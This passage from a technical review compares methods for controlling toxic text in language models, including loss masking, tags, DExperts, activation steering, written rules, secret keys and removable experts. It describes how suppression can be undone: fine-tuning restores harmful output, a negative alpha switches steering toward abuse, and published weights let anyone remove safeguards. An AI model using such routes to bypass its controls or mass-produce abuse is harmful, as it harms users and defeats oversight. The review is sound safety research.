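Pruning experiments give independent evidence that a model can lose much of its ability to generate a kind of text while still recognising it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that pruning sharply reduced harmful responses but left the models largely able to detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored generation, though some of the restored answers copied the form of harmful advice without its useful details. The loss of such details would probably protect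 less against abusive text, because insults contain few technical details.

Wang and colleagues argue that their method, SLUNG, stops a model from ever learning to generate the unwanted text. They did not test how easily someone could later teach a SLUNG model to write abuse, and they leave resistance to attacks for future work.

The closest evidence comes from medical text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine. One method was loss masking, as in masked SLUNG, and another replaced each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never saw it. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted that text as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the masked model needed 3 times as many fine-tuning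 tokens as a model treated with a leading unlearning method after pretraining, and the placeholder model needed 13 times as many.

Masking therefore gave about a quarter of the protection that hiding the text completely did. Rathi and Radford had expected that a model might form useful representations of tokens it could see but did not have to predict. SLUNG is designed to produce this effect, which they consider a weakness. A model that understands abuse well may be easier to teach to write it.

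Rathi and Radford also found that masking was about ten times less effective when they began it 40% of the way through training instead of at the start. SLUNG could begin near the end of training in the Reddit experiment because OLMo's earlier data was already fairly clean. A developer with an unfiltered dataset would need to label and mask the toxic text throughout pretraining.

The medical results may not carry over fully to abuse. Models trained on filtered data could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford think this was easy because the models only had to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. Abuse mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so a model may need to see it in context to recognise it. That supports keeping toxic text visible, as SLUNG does.

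A more recent experiment suggests that masking the loss on even a single token can affect a model's later behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that saw an invented marker word throughout a late stage of pretraining. One model, trained with the loss on the marker masked, learned to respond to the marker without learning to write it. After fine-tuning on risky advice, this model behaved markedly more safely than one that had also learned to predict the marker. The paper does not establish why, and the experiment masked the marker, not the unsafe content.

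### How much of the need for a switch remains

SLUNG is a serious alternative to a switch if the model only needs to recognise toxic text. The operator needs only one model, and the public chatbot keeps the ability to recognise abuse that it would lose if the toxic text were switched off. But the Reddit experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model, one source of toxic text and one recognition test, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now offer the public.

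SLUNG can't supply toxic examples for training other classifiers, and it doesn't help researchers who study how models come to write abuse. For either purpose, researchers would need a second model, which they could make by fine-tuning the SLUNG model on toxic text with the ordinary loss. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for dual-use knowledge, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The second is made by training the missing content back in, so extra training serves as a form of switch in place of a removable module.

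SLUNG also sets the boundary between acceptable and toxic text during training. If the developer later decides the classifier was too strict about reclaimed slurs, for example, the developer must relabel the text and retrain the model. A removable module has a similar problem, because someone must decide which text goes into it, but the operator can include or exclude the whole module without retraining.

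Better labels could make the boundary more useful, though not easier to move. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) chooses tokens by estimating how much each one contributes to a model's toxic output, then suppresses their effect during training. The estimates can come from a model with 7.5 times fewer parameters than the one being trained. Such labels might spare the harmless words in a toxic sentence, which matters most for the unlikelihood loss.

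A developer might also train a model to recognise toxic text well without changing the loss. Li and colleagues trained models normally on data that included 4chan text, then steered them away from toxicity by adjusting their activations during generation. With steering, toxic output fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxic output increased again but stayed below that of a steered model trained only on clean text. Wang and colleagues did not compare SLUNG with steering. The main difference is that Li and colleagues' models learn to write abuse during pretraining, so anyone with the weights can run them without steering.

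## Controlling what the model says while the content stays in its weights

A developer can also let a model learn to write abuse and then control how much of it reaches the reader. This suppresses the toxic text but leaves it in the weights. The operator sets the switch when the model runs, using a tag in front of the text, a number in the formula for choosing the next word, a shift in the model's activations, a written rule or a secret key. Moderators and the public can use the same trained model with different settings.

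### Tags learned in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, built the setting into pretraining. They scored every sentence in the training data with a toxicity classifier, then put a "good" tag in front of sentences that scored below a chosen threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The model trained on the tagged text with the ordinary next-token loss, so it learned to write both kinds of sentence and to match each kind with its tag. The operator switches abuse off by putting the "good" tag in front of the text the model is about to write.

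Labeling errors limit how clean the output can be. Suppose that, at some point in a sentence, the training data continues with a mild word 60% of the time and with an insult 40% of the time. With perfect labels, the insult would never follow a good tag. But if the classifier tags every mild sentence as good and misses one insult in ten, 4% of the sentences contain the insult and carry a good tag. A model that had learned the data perfectly would then write the insult after a good tag with probability 0.04 / (0.60 + 0.04) ≈ 0.06.

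Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and scored the toxicity of 4,096 texts that each model wrote without a prompt. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with tags. Compared with the ordinary model, the tagged model was slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage and about as good at language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues also tried the unlikelihood loss, one of the two losses that SLUNG uses. The resulting model best resisted prompts chosen to provoke abuse, but it was very poor at predicting last words.

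Tagging reduced toxicity less when a model switched to tagged text halfway through training than when it saw tags from the start. Prompts written to provoke abuse also weakened the effect. Toxicity rose over ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts and had not levelled off by the end, although it stayed well below the ordinary model's.

Other tests of tagging gave weaker results. Li and colleagues tried two tagging methods from another team in Olmo-1B. On ToxiGen prompts, the tags roughly halved the toxicity score, from 41.4 to 22.0 with one method and 19.0 with the other, on a scale of 0 to 100. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively.

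Researchers who need abusive examples would use the bad tag, but Korbak and colleagues generated text with the good tag in these tests, so the results don't indicate how well the bad tag would work. In principle, the model could also classify toxicity by comparing a post's probability after each tag. If a post is 8 times as probable after the bad tag as after the good tag, and one post in ten is toxic, Bayes' rule gives odds of 8 × 1/9, or a 47% chance that this post is toxic.

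### An adjustable strength

Tags require the developer to label the pretraining data. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, put the control outside the main model instead, so their method also works on a model that someone else has trained. They fine-tuned two extra language models on public comments. The expert learned from comments that no annotator had called toxic, and the anti-expert from comments that at least half the annotators had called toxic. At each step the system combines the probabilities from the two extra models with those from the main model, called the base:

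P ∝ P_base · (P_expert / P_anti)^α.

The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. A word becomes more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and less likely if the expert gives it a lower one. The number α sets the size of these changes.

In the same choice between a mild word and an insult, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expert 0.9 and 0.1, and the anti-expert 0.3 and 0.7. At α = 1, the mild word gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.9/0.3 = 1.8 and the insult gets 0.4 × 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.057. Dividing by the total gives the insult a probability of about 0.03.

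| α | Weight of the mild word | Weight of the insult | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.057 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.93 |

The public chatbot could run at α = 1, while researchers who need abusive examples could run the same three models at α = −1. At α = 0, the other two models have no effect on the base model's output.

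Liu and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They set α to 2 and generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They measured fluency by the output's perplexity under a larger model, with lower perplexity indicating more fluent text.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
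| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| Small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| Large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.334 |

The small pair reduced toxicity as much as the large pair but produced less fluent text. The contrast between the two extra models matters more than either alone. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from the non-toxic expert, 46.4% of prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Human raters judged the steered output less toxic than GPT-2's and equally fluent. Fine-tuning both extra models on about 650 comments each was enough to match the best earlier method, and took roughly three minutes on one processor.

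Liu and colleagues did not try a negative α for toxicity, but they did for sentiment, using extra models trained on positive and negative film reviews. On neutral prompts, half of GPT-2's continuations were positive. The share rose to 94% at α = 3.2 and fell to 4% at α = −3.2. Steering a positive prompt to a negative continuation was easier than the reverse, so abuse may also be easier to switch on than off. They acknowledge that someone could use this kind of control to generate hateful text automatically.

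The base model limits how much abuse a negative α can produce. Before combining the probabilities, the system discards every word outside the most likely 90% of the base model's distribution, so the extra models can only reweight the words that remain. If the base model has learned little abuse, few insults will be left for them to promote.

In 2026, Surana and colleagues tested a replication of the DExperts steering method with a small GPT-2 as the base. They lowered α from 2 to 1.5 because the text had become repetitive. Their clean result on ordinary prompts came from one continuation per prompt, a much easier test than generating 25 per prompt. They reported no fluency score, so the perplexities above are a better guide to how much the method reduces quality. On ToxiGen they ran only the steered model, so it is unclear how much the steering helped.

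Their replication was also much slower than the original. The average time per continuation rose from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, and the original slowdown with large extra models was 3.6 times. Most of the tenfold increase therefore probably comes from how Surana and colleagues ran the models. On ToxiGen they measured 3.2 seconds and attributed the further increase to harder prompts, but they allowed 30 tokens instead of 20, which alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

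A related method, Goodtriever, keeps the toxic examples in a searchable store instead of a model. It uses the same formula as DExperts, but gets the expert and anti-expert probabilities by looking up similar passages in a non-toxic and a toxic store and checking which words came next. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods across six languages. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.37 to 0.27 with DExperts and to 0.23 with Goodtriever. An operator can remove a document by deleting it from the store, without retraining, but the base model still holds whatever abuse it learned in pretraining.

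The reduction also differed by language. DExperts lowered toxicity by 44% in Russian but by only 16% in Portuguese. An operator who tests the switch only in English could wrongly conclude that it turns off abuse in every language.

### Steering a model that has seen more abuse

Li and colleagues argue that toxic pretraining data can make toxicity easier to suppress later. They reason that the ability to write abuse is likely to survive post-training anyway, so a developer might do better to strengthen the model's concept of toxicity so that the operator can control it more precisely.

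Their main method, activation steering, starts from the probes on attention heads. Each probe gives a direction v, of length 1, along which toxic text differs from harmless text. Li and colleagues chose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations away from toxicity. In simplified form, the change to a head's activations a is

a′ = a − s · v,

where s is the strength. They used strengths of 4, 8 and 12. An operator could set s to 0 for moderators and to 8 for the public. Adding a fixed vector to 30 heads also takes far less computation than running two extra models.

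Entanglement matters because steering also affects any concept whose direction overlaps with v. A shift of strength 8 moves an unrelated concept by 4 if the overlap is 0.5, but by only 0.8 if the overlap is 0.1. More toxic training text should reduce this overlap and so let the operator steer harder before the model's other abilities suffer.

Li and colleagues tested this on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections and measured the next-token loss on general web text. The toxicity scores again run from 0 to 100:

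| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

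At every steering strength, the model trained on 4chan text is less toxic than the C4 model. But the same strength also does more damage to its general ability, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the C4 model with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit is clearest with weak steering, where the 4chan model is about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the C4 model with medium steering, but has a lower loss.

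The advantage on ToxiGen may come partly from the experiment's design, because Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. Strong steering probably worsens the 4chan model's text prediction too much for a public chatbot. With it, the loss is 3.23 instead of 2.60, so perplexity is 1.9 times as high.

Other forms of suppression also worked better on the models trained on 4chan text. After direct preference optimisation, the C4 model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, the scores were much closer, at 28.0 and 25.8. A written instruction to be respectful lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 24.8 but hardly changed the C4 model's. These results make it less likely that the benefit depends on one steering method.

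Li and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their claim of a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text out of pretraining data. They used one model size, at most 26 billion training tokens and one source of toxic text, and trained each mixture only twice. They advise developers to find the best share of toxic text by experiment, since 10% may not suit larger models. The strategy also makes a failure of control more serious, because without any control the 4chan model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the model trained only on C4.

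### Written safety rules

An operator may want finer distinctions than a single strength can express. For example, a moderator might need the model to quote a slur from a reported post but not to write new insults about a user. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow safety rules that the operator writes in ordinary language. The rules go in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In one example, a game company's rules allow slurs and threats but not severed limbs. The paper also mentions managers of harassment training, who need to recognise many forms of discriminatory language.

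An authorised user, such as a safety expert at the game company, submits the rules to the model's provider, which reviews and may change them. The public cannot choose the rules and gets access only to the version with the approved ones.

To train the model, Zhang and colleagues paired each risky request with four different sets of rules, so the model saw the same request both allowed and forbidden. They gave each possible answer a few penalty points for risky content that the rules allow, more for not answering the request, and the most for content that the rules forbid. The model should therefore answer when the rules allow it and refuse when the only alternative is to break them. They made 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers this way and used them for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

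They evaluated the result with a score that averages h × f over all the test requests. Here h is the helpfulness of the answer, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 if the answer follows the rules and −1 if it breaks them. A model that refuses everything scores 0. The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through post-training:

| Method | Score | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
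|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and five example answers in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Trained to follow rules | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Trained, with a second check of each answer | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% |

The trained model was far more useful than the untrained one but broke the rules almost three times as often. For a public chatbot, an operator might prefer the more cautious untrained model despite its lower score. The training matters more for the moderators' version, where unnecessary refusals are the main problem. When the rules concerned kinds of content left out of the training, the trained model broke them in 8.0% of its answers.

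Most of the test requests came from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers, so everyday users would probably see fewer violations. The results also combine many kinds of risky content and don't report toxic text separately. In a smaller test with 200 requests and rules written by safety specialists, human judges found that 77% of answers were helpful and followed the rules, while 8% were helpful but broke them. Requests that mixed allowed and forbidden content were especially difficult.

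### A key that unlocks the content

The rules in the system prompt describe what the model may say. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to answer questions on a restricted subject only when the system prompt contains a secret key. The key is ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which gives about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, too many for anyone to find the right one by guessing.

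The training uses direct preference optimisation. For a restricted question x and the key k, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log [f(y⁺ | k, x) / f₀(y⁺ | k, x)] − β log [f(y⁻ | k, x) / f₀(y⁻ | k, x)]).

Here f is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and f₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer y⁺ more likely and the rejected answer y⁻ less likely. The preferred answer is a detailed one and the rejected answer is a refusal when the key is present, and the reverse when the key is missing. The model also trains on unrestricted questions, which it should answer without a key.

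The main test restricted medical content, using about 7,300 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum. In a second test, the model's owner chose specific information to protect. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the key controlled access effectively and that the model kept its general abilities. They did not test toxic text. That restriction might be harder for a model to learn, because a request about a sitcom or a football match can lead to abuse without mentioning it, while a medical question is usually easy to recognize.

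They prefer one model with a key over separate models because each extra version needs its own training and maintenance. They also argue against a filter outside the model. If the model has no information about who is asking, it may mix restricted and public information in the same answer, and the filter would then block the whole answer.

Written rules avoid that problem without a secret key. The provider's server can check a user's login and add the rules for moderators or the rules for the public to the system prompt. If a moderator leaves, the provider can cancel the login immediately. A key in the weights is harder to withdraw, because anyone who has learned it can use it until the developer retrains the model. For a service that the provider runs, an ordinary login with separate rules looks like the better choice.

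### When suppression is enough

The common objection to all these switches is that the model still holds the toxic text it learned, so someone may be able to recover it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the paper that introduced the prompt collection, questioned whether further training could make a model forget toxic pretraining data. Models trained further on non-toxic text were less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but could still produce abuse when given one. Later experiments strengthen the objection, because fine-tuning on harmless text brought much of the toxicity back.

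The argument for suppression is that it takes little effort, is reversible, and is adequate when users can't alter the model. Someone who reaches a chatbot only through a website can't fine-tune it, change α or turn off the steering. For that user, the risk depends on how often the suppression fails in use, whatever the weights contain. The operator can also rewrite the rules the same day if they block harmless posts.

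The reply is stronger for toxic text than for dangerous technical knowledge. Someone determined to get an insult can write one themselves, so recovering the model's ability gains them little. The more realistic dangers are that ordinary users see abuse they didn't ask for and that someone generates it in large quantities. Suppression reduces the first danger directly. A provider can also limit how much each account generates to reduce the second.

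An operator who relies on suppression has to control access to the setting as carefully as access to the moderators' version. In the two-word example, a wrong sign on α raises the probability of an insult from 0.03 to 0.93. With DExperts, the operator must also keep the anti-expert, a model trained to write abuse, running on its servers, because the public version uses it to suppress abusive output.

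Suppression is not enough if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can turn it off. It is also not enough when someone has a claim on the data. For example, if the author of a private post wants it removed from the model, keeping it out of the chatbot's answers would not satisfy that request.

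## Keeping each dataset in a module that can be unplugged

A developer who plans to publish the public model's weights needs a stronger safeguard than suppression. One option is to confine what the model learns from each dataset to a separate module and leave the module trained on toxic data out of the public version.

Most designs build these modules from feed-forward blocks. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, a feed-forward block comes after the attention heads and processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward blocks side by side, called experts, and a router decides which of them process each token. If one expert learns only from toxic text, an operator can delete it and keep the rest of the network.

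### One expert for each source of text

Before FlexOlmo, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) proposed in *DEMIX Layers* that developers could disable experts after training if those experts had learned from content they might want to remove, such as hate speech. DEMix has one expert in every layer for each of eight sources: news sentences, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and product reviews. During training, each document is processed only by the expert for its source, so the Reddit expert learns only from Reddit.

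When the model runs, it may not know where a text comes from. It estimates this with Bayes' rule:

P(source j | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | source j) · P(source j).

The first term on the right is the probability the model assigns to the text when it uses only expert j. The model then weights the experts in proportion to the results. An operator switches a source off by leaving its expert out of the mixture.

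Gururangan and colleagues tested this on their smallest model, which has 512 million parameters and runs 125 million of them on each processor. They measured perplexity on each source with all eight experts on, with the matching expert off, and after retraining the model from scratch without that source. The last column below shows the rise in perplexity from switching the expert off as a share of the rise from never training on the source.

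| Source | All experts on | Matching expert off | Retrained without the source | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
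| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

Switching off the Reddit expert closed about 79% of the gap. The model still predicted Reddit comments somewhat better than a model that had never trained on them, so some of what it learned from Reddit must be outside the Reddit expert. Most Reddit comments are not abusive, so the 79% figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ability to write abuse was lost when the expert was switched off.

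For web pages and news articles, the model with the expert off did worse than the retrained reference, though the references may have had an unfair advantage. Gururangan and colleagues needed eight experts for their hardware, so they replaced the missing source with old books from Project Gutenberg. Each reference therefore had eight working experts, while the model with an expert off had seven, and the books expert may have helped with general prose.

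The leftover ability is probably in the attention heads and the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network), which all eight sources share. Training on Reddit updates these shared parameters, and deleting the Reddit expert doesn't reverse the updates. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that removing an expert "offers no guarantee of having fully forgotten content" from its source. They suspect that most of what is specific to a source is in its expert, and the results in the table are consistent with that.

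Attention layers may matter for toxic text in particular. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's activations on toxic and neutral prompts to find the layers most associated with toxicity. In the paper's main example, the method identifies one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. This is only a correlation in one example, but it is a reason not to assume that feed-forward experts would hold everything a model learns from abusive text.

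Gururangan and colleagues also tried adding experts to a finished model. They copied the existing expert closest to the new source and trained only the copy. Because the original parameters stayed frozen, the model could not forget its earlier training, and deleting the new expert would restore the original model exactly, although they did not discuss this use.

### How FlexOlmo trains its modules

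FlexOlmo applies this principle to every optional dataset. Its designers mainly wanted organisations to contribute to a model without sharing their data, so each dataset's owner must be able to train a module alone. Shi and colleagues build the model in five steps:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public text. Everyone who contributes a module starts from this model.
2. The owner of dataset Dᵢ builds a network with two experts in each layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward block. The owner freezes the first expert and the attention layers, and trains only the second expert, Mᵢ, on Dᵢ.
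3. The owner also trains a row of numbers, rᵢ, that tells the router which tokens to send to Mᵢ. The row starts as the average of vectors that a separate, ready-made model produces for 1,000 documents from the owner's dataset. The public expert has its own row, which stays frozen.
4. The developer puts all the experts side by side and stacks their rows into a router matrix W.
5. To switch a dataset off, the operator deletes its expert and its row. The remaining model needs no further training.

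If x is the vector that represents a token when it reaches the experts, the router computes a score for every expert, r(x) = Wx. The layer's output is

y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) · Mᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores.

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a model has three active experts, one public, one news and one toxic, and a token in an abusive post gets scores of 1, 0 and 2. The weights are then 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the toxic expert contributes most of the output. If the operator deletes that expert and its row, the other two scores stay the same in this layer and their weights become 0.73 and 0.27. Later layers then receive a different vector, so their scores may change too.

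Each owner trains a module to work with the same frozen public expert, which makes the modules compatible with each other. In a smaller version with four experts, leaving out this coordinated training lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router has a related problem, because each row is trained only against the public row, not against the other owners' rows. The router could therefore send a module tokens that another module would handle better. Shi and colleagues make each module more selective by adding a negative number, bᵢ, to its score during training, so that the module wins a token only if rᵢ · x + bᵢ is greater than the public expert's score. Without bᵢ, the average fell from 46.7 to 45.8.

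### What the modules add

The full model has eight experts, one public and seven in removable modules. The router picks four of them for each token, so 20 billion of the model's 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Each dataset owner trains for 50 billion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for the public model. Because each of the seven datasets can be included or left out, there are 128 possible profiles, and the same experts can serve all of them without a separate training run for each.

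Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the full FlexOlmo, a relative gain of 24%. Shi and colleagues report a headline gain of 41%, which these averages don't reproduce. About half of the 10-point gain comes from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. The public model was very weak at both, so the modules had a lot to add. A toxic module might add less to toxicity recognition, because ordinary web text already teaches a model something about abuse.

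Keeping the datasets apart lowers performance compared with training on them together, if the jointly trained model has enough computation to see all the data. The four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together reached 51.5 with twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, the ordinary model saw only half as much data and reached 46.3.

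Shi and colleagues tested the off switch by deleting the news module. The score for writing news fell, and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This is the closest published test to the proposed use for toxic text, but it is weak because the public model already wrote news nearly as well as the full model, scoring 76.0 compared with 80.7. The scores also came from another language model that judged how well each continuation of a news article was written, so a model could do well without having learned anything from the news dataset. A similar result for toxic text would mean that the public chatbot could still write abuse, only slightly less fluently.

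### Whether deleting a module removes everything

In the basic design, deleting a module completely removes its data, as claimed. Training on dataset Dᵢ changes only the expert Mᵢ and its part of the router, and the operator deletes both. No other module depends on them, because each owner trained separately from the same public model. The remaining model is therefore the same one the developer would have built without Dᵢ. FlexOlmo thus meets the definition of exact unlearning without any retraining, provided that the retrained reference is built by the same modular procedure.

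If the model has one toxic module, deleting it leaves only the public expert. Softmax then gives that expert a weight of 1, so every layer computes exactly what it did in the original public model. The operator of the public chatbot could serve that original model and never load the module.

An optional step in the FlexOlmo recipe weakens the guarantee. After merging, the developer may tune all the router rows together, which trains the router for the first time to choose among all the modules. The tuning uses only public text, but the private datasets influence which public text it uses. For each dataset, Shi and colleagues train a small classifier to tell the owner's documents from public ones, then use it to select the public documents that look most like the owner's. They tune every row, including the public expert's, on these selections and a sample of general public text.

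If one module were toxic, this step would let its data affect the rest of the model in two ways. The toxic dataset would influence which public documents the developer used for tuning. The toxic expert would also be active during tuning, so the other rows would adjust to it. For example, the public expert's row might learn to leave hostile posts to the toxic expert. The other rows would keep those adjustments even if the operator later deleted the toxic expert and its row.

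The trace is probably too small to hold much text, since the router has only about 1 million of the model's 37 billion parameters (eight rows of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers). It is more likely to affect routing, and hostile posts might go to a poorly suited expert once the toxic one is gone. The news test measured only task scores, so it would not have detected either effect. But even a small trace means the model differs from the one the developer would have built without the data, so a promise of complete removal should not cover the tuned version.

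A developer can avoid the problem with little loss in performance by not tuning the router. Without tuning, FlexOlmo's average was 51.3 instead of 52.4, and it did better on mathematics. The developer could also tune a separate router for each profile, using only the modules and selections that the profile allows. Tuning took 5 billion tokens, so this is practical for two profiles but less so for 128.

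Post-training, which a public chatbot needs, creates a larger difficulty. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the modular approach to this stage and found that freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. A module for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 when they unfroze the input embeddings and the output layer. For modules trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, they unfroze every shared layer. When merging the modules, they averaged the shared layers across all of the modules.

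Averaging the modules' shared weights would leave part of a deleted module in the model. If four modules each change a shared weight, the merged weight includes a quarter of each change, and deleting one module's experts does not remove its quarter. This is an inference from Morrison and colleagues' method, since they did not test removal. An operator who had saved each module's shared layers could average them again without the toxic module's and retrain the small router. The operator could instead finish post-training the public model first and then add the toxic module with everything else frozen, though the module might then follow moderators' instructions less well.

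None of these precautions affects toxic text in the public data. FlexOlmo's public model learned from general web text. Shi and colleagues removed news and creative writing to use as separate datasets, but they do not mention a toxicity filter. Unplugging every module will not remove any abuse the public model learned to write. The guarantee covers only the text in the module, so it does not protect users of the public chatbot from abuse learned elsewhere.

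### Smaller modules

In FlexOlmo, each module adds about 4.3 billion parameters. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, shrink the modules by storing only an approximation of how each one differs from the public expert. If W₀ is a weight matrix in the public expert and Wᵢ is the matching one in a module, they compute the difference Wᵢ − W₀ and approximate it by a product of two thin matrices:

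Wᵢ ≈ W₀ + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the rank. A higher rank gives a closer approximation but takes more memory, at about 1.45 million parameters per unit of rank. A module of rank 16 has 23 million parameters, less than 1% of the full size.

The team started from the public expert and the six available FlexOlmo modules. Their best version gave each module its own rank and had 10.75 billion parameters, compared with 33.27 billion for the same modules at full size. With four experts active, it averaged 47.18 on six groups of general tests, compared with 45.46 for the full-size version. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that the Danish researchers behind the project worked independently of Ai2 and wanted a model that could run on consumer hardware.

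Surprisingly, throwing away most of a module improved it, possibly because a smaller module changes the public model less and so does less damage to its general abilities. In the best version, the news module had a rank of 1, which leaves 0.04% of its original size. Shi and colleagues reported an average of 47.5 for the public model alone on the same six groups of tests. The two teams ran the tests differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the small modules may have added little on these tests. Pirchert and colleagues did not test news writing or code generation, where a loss of specialised ability would be easiest to see.

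If a compressed toxic module could still recognize toxicity, moderators could download a small file and add it to a public model they already had. Scores on knowledge tests generally peaked at low ranks and scores on reasoning tests at high ones, but no one has measured the rank at which toxicity recognition peaks. Pirchert and colleagues did not test removal, but it should work as in FlexOlmo, because the small module is added to a public expert that never changes and they did not tune the router afterwards.

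### Toxicity does not follow the edges of a dataset

These designs work best when the material to remove comes from one place. A newspaper that withdraws its archive can identify the exact files. Toxic text is spread across forum posts, product reviews, novels, news reports and court opinions. Deleting a Reddit module would remove a lot of harmless conversation from the public version and leave in the abuse from other sources.

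Even the sources overlap. When Gururangan and colleagues used their model to estimate where Reddit comments came from, it assigned about 80% to Reddit, 11% to web pages and 8% to news articles. If the Reddit expert is removed, the web and news experts can therefore partly replace it.

A developer could instead define the toxic dataset by its content, running a toxicity classifier over all the training text before pretraining and moving everything it flags into that dataset. Shi and colleagues created their news and creative writing datasets this way, with a classifier that sorts web pages by type. The switch would then be only as accurate as the classifier. Suppose that 2% of a trillion-token collection is toxic and the classifier finds 90% of it. The module would get 18 billion toxic tokens, and 2 billion would stay in the public data. The public version would also lack any harmless text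 that the classifier flagged by mistake.

The classifier also has to sort whole documents, because DEMix and FlexOlmo both assign each document to one module. When a long forum thread contains a single abusive reply, putting the thread in the toxic module withholds the harmless replies from the public model, but leaving it in the public data means the public model trains on the abuse too.

A newer design lets the groups form by themselves. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) argue in *EMO* that fixed domain labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain and shaped by human bias. Ai2, where all three worked on the project, acknowledges in its FlexMoRE post that FlexOlmo's structure is only as good as the categories people choose in advance. EMO has 128 small experts in each layer. For each document, the router picks a limited pool of experts, and every token must use experts from that pool. Documents on similar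 subjects come to use similar pools without being labelled.

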